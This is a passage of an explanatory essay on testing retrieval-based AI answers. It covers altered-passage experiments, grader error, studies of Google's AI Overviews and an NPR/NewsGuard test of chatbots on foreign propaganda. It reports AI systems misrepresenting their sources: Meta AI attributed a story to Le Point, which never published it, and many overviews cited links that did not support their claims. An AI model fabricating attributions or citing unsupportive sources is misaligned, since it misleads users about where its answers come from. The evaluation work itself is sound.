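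The edits also failed often, because software can't change a number in a passage that has none. When the software tried to alter all three passages, it succeeded in 37% of cases when inserting negations, 29% when swapping names and 6% when changing numbers. The earlier version ranked the three kinds of edit by the harm they did, but Fasolino withdrew the ranking because some kinds had altered more text than others. The next table sorts the new results by the number of passages the software actually altered.

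| Passages altered | Runs | Right answers lost | Replies that repeat an altered value | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Each row now has the right label, but the rows contain different questions because an edit is possible only where there is something to change. That difference may explain some of the rise in lost answers. The paper calls these answers "fooled", but with three altered passages the model abstained far more often than it repeated a false value.

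### The effect of the instruction

Fasolino also tested the model without any passages, and it answered correctly in 83.7% of runs, compared with 77.6% with unaltered passages. The difference is nine runs out of 147, or three questions asked three times each, so it could be due to chance. But with irrelevant passages, the model abstained in every run.

The prompt told the model to answer only from the context or decline, so this result doesn't mean that irrelevant text destroyed its ability to answer. In the runs without passages, the prompt told it to answer from its own knowledge. The comparison therefore changes both the passages and the instruction. To separate their effects, a tester would also need to supply irrelevant passages while allowing the model to use its own knowledge.

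In many retrieval tests, the model is instructed to decline if the documents lack the answer. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRGB Benchmark* that this distorts comparisons, because models that follow instructions better are more likely to refuse. A model with a low score may therefore have been following the instruction rather than misreading the documents.

### Memorised answers and invented ones

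A correct answer doesn't show that a model used its documents if it could have answered without them. Tan and colleagues address this by changing the facts in the documents. For a question such as when Mozart performed the Turkish March, they have a language model write a document with a gap where the date belongs. They then make several versions with different dates and change the answer key to match, so a model that always gives the same date from memory can't be right on every version.

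In tests with three versions of each question, each using a different value, Qwen2.5 models of all sizes answered some versions correctly and others incorrectly for around 30% of the questions. A test with only one version per question would have missed this inconsistency, although some of it may be ordinary variation between runs.

If the model learned the real date in training, the substituted date creates a memory conflict, and the model loses marks if it does not rely on the altered document, as in FaithEval's counterfactual task. Using fictional people and companies, as Schuster and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

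Invented conflicts can also be too easy to spot. Fasolino's software took its replacements from a fixed table, so it could place a tower in "Madrid, Germany". Real outdated pages rarely contradict themselves this way, and the experiments with coherent falsehoods showed that models respond very differently to well-written evidence.

### Graders and answer keys

Automatic grading can introduce its own errors. Fasolino points out that a program searching for the word "Paris" will accept "Madrid, not Paris". Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4 models tended to shorten a full date to the month and year, while smaller models copied it word for word and so matched the answer key more often.

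Abstentions can also distort test results. Fasolino's earlier measure of unsupported answers counted every abstention as supported. As the passages got worse, the model abstained more, and the rate of unsupported answers appeared to fall from 28.9% to 12.2%. Among replies that gave a firm answer, it fell only from 33.1% to 25.4%.

Language models can grade meaning instead of matching words, but their mistakes matter most when the errors they are looking for are rare. Let *u* be the true share of unsupported claims, *a* the share of supported claims that the grader wrongly flags, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it misses. The grader will report a share of

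$$o=(1-b)\,u+a\,(1-u)$$

If 5% of claims are unsupported, a grader that misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the supported claims will report an unsupported rate of 9.25%, nearly double the true rate. The distortion is larger for whole answers. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of supported claims will flag about 23% of fully supported answers that contain 13 claims each, since 1 − 0.98¹³ is about 0.23.

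The tasks or the answer key may also be faulty. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks for this reason. If each error made a correct solution count as a failure, a perfect agent would score only 52% on the full set. Tan and colleagues looked for faulty questions by giving strong models the right documents without noise, then manually checking the roughly 30% of questions that several models failed. This catches mistakes that make models look worse, but it can miss faulty questions that the models pass.

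### Google's AI Overviews

Studies of finished products avoid some of these problems because the questions go to the real search engine and model. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. It used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions, in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. One language model graded the answers, and another checked whether the linked sources supported each statement.

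The accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91% over 4,326 searches, according to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links also rose, from 37% in the first round to 56% in the second.

The 56% is a share of correct answers, although Sims describes it as a share of searches in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*. About 51% of all overviews (0.56 × 0.91) were therefore correct but not fully supported. Oumi reports that another 39% were both correct and fully supported, and the two figures add up to roughly the 91% that were correct. Oumi's definition requires a trustworthy answer to be both correct and supported, so 61% of overviews would be untrustworthy, rather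 than the 50% in its headline.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. It prefers SimpleQA Verified, which has about a quarter of the questions and whose answers have been checked. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. That limits how much errors in the answer key could matter, although three points would still be a third of the apparent 9% error rate. Oumi's reply doesn't address the objection about ordinary searches, which are probably easier than questions chosen to be difficult.

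Oumi's support figures cover only overviews whose links all pointed to specific fragments of text, and Oumi checked the claims only against those fragments. It acknowledges that Gemini may have used other parts of the pages, or sources that the overview didn't list. A claim that appears two paragraphs below the linked fragment could therefore count as unsupported.

### One claim in nine

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used searches closer to everyday ones. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google and received 7,583 overviews. They split the overviews into separate claims and used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to compare 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages.

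| Relation to the cited pages | Share of claims | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. (The source describes a loop around it, without entering orbit.) |
| The pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024. (One page gives 2023.) |

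The unsupported claims in the last three rows make up 11.0% of all claims. They were unevenly spread, since 41.9% of overviews had none, compared with about 22% if every overview had 13 claims and the unsupported ones were scattered at random.

Some of the 11% comes from the method, because Xu and colleagues didn't collect pages from Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which the overviews often cited. They estimate that if those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That estimate seems too low by their own definitions, because a claim that one page supports and another contradicts still counts as unsupported (the table's last row). Reclassifying only the claims that no collected page mentioned lowers the rate to about 6.7%.

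Live information caused other false alarms. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which is mostly weather, appeared to be supported. Google had taken the temperatures from a live feed, and the numbers had changed by the time the researchers saved the cited pages.

The error could also be in the other direction. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98, but only 20 of the 100 were verdicts of clear support, the label that covers 85% of all claims. One of those 20 was too generous. With so few cases, the true rate of such mistakes could be from almost zero to about 25%, although some of them would only be vague support labeled as clear.

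Oumi found that links supported 67% of claims, compared with 89% in the study by Xu and colleagues. The two studies tested nearly the same product, but Oumi used harder questions, a different grader and shorter pieces of evidence. Xu and colleagues also counted a claim as supported if a page backed it only in broader terms. The gap is therefore weak evidence of whether Google's system got better or worse between the two studies.

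Sims arrives at a popular estimate of more than 57 million wrong answers an hour by multiplying Google's roughly 5 trillion searches a year by an error rate of one in ten. This assumes that every search produces an overview, but only 13.7% of the trending queries in the paper did. At that rate, the total would be about 8 million an hour, still assuming that ordinary searches are as difficult as SimpleQA.

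### Chatbots and foreign propaganda

Neither study looked specifically at topics on which someone is trying to spread falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of such topics, run with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

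The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. A reply counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI's reply to a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France did not meet this standard. The chatbot attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

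NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. A results page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood. This standard is lenient, because a reader could still click on a false link first on a page that passed. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, mainly on Bing, while Google's summaries debunked most of the stories.

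These results are encouraging but imprecise. If the 180 replies were independent, the margin of error on the three-quarters figure would be about 6 percentage points. But the six chatbots draw on much the same web, so they may well fail on the same stories. If each story counted as one observation, the margin would be about 22 points.

Every story in the test was also false, so a chatbot that rejected all surprising news would get a perfect score. Only a test that included true but surprising stories could rule out this explanation for a high score.

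Google called the questions "rare" and argued that many of the failed replies still offered useful context and links. Their rarity is a fair objection when estimating how often users get false answers, but it matters less when studying what happens once propaganda reaches the search results.

Earlier audits suggest that the rate of false claims depends partly on how often chatbots refuse to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that in NewsGuard's tests, the share of replies with false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero as chatbots gained access to live web pages. Excluding refusals, the share with false claims rose from 26% to 35%, so about half of the overall increase could come from chatbots answering questions they used to refuse.

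Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. NPR judged the gist of each reply, whereas a Forum AI study looked for any factual error and found at least one in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two results are compatible because a reply can reject a false story and still get a date wrong.

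Products also change once a test is published. Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the searches it failed, and Google has updated some of its replies. Repeating the same questions would partly measure those fixes.

### Was it the search or the model?

All three product studies tested retrieval and generation together, so their scores don't reveal how well the model handles imperfect context. Let *S* be the share of questions for which the search finds sufficient context, and let *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>0</sub> be the model's accuracy with and without it. Then

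$$\text{accuracy}=S\,a_1+(1-S)\,a_0$$

Suppose *S* is 80%, *a*<sub>1</sub> is 95% and *a*<sub>0</sub> is 45%. Overall accuracy is then 85%, the same as in Oumi's first round. It rises to 91% if the search improves and *S* reaches 92%, or if the search stays the same but the new model has learned more facts in training and *a*<sub>0</sub> reaches 75%. In neither case is the model better at using the documents it receives.

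A closed-book test on the same questions would help separate these explanations. Sims reports that in Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave false answers 28% of the time without search. If that applied to the same questions and model, many of the correct overviews could have come from memory, which would help explain why so many had links that didn't support them. But the overviews may have used a different model. The Ukrainian newspaper Слово reports in *ШІ-огляди Google видають "мільйони брехливих відповідей" щогодини* that Google told Ars Technica its system picks a model for each query, more often a fast Gemini Flash than the slower and more accurate Pro.

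A claim that no cited page mentions is similarly ambiguous. It may be fabricated, or it may come from the model's training data or from a retrieved page that the overview didn't cite. Google told NPR that overviews can combine several related searches.

The sources a chatbot cites don't show whether bad search results caused its error, either. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in replies that failed to debunk a story. Bad search results may have misled the model, or it may have already treated the story as true and then cited pages that told it.

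Individual errors can be more informative than the totals because they can suggest whether better search results would have helped. Слово describes two from Oumi's test. For a question about the year Bob Marley's former home became a museum, Google's overview cited three pages. Two gave no date, and the third, from Wikipedia, contained an error. Better search results might have prevented that mistake. For a question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview stated that no such institution existed, but linked to its official website. The search had found the right site, so improving it would probably not have helped.
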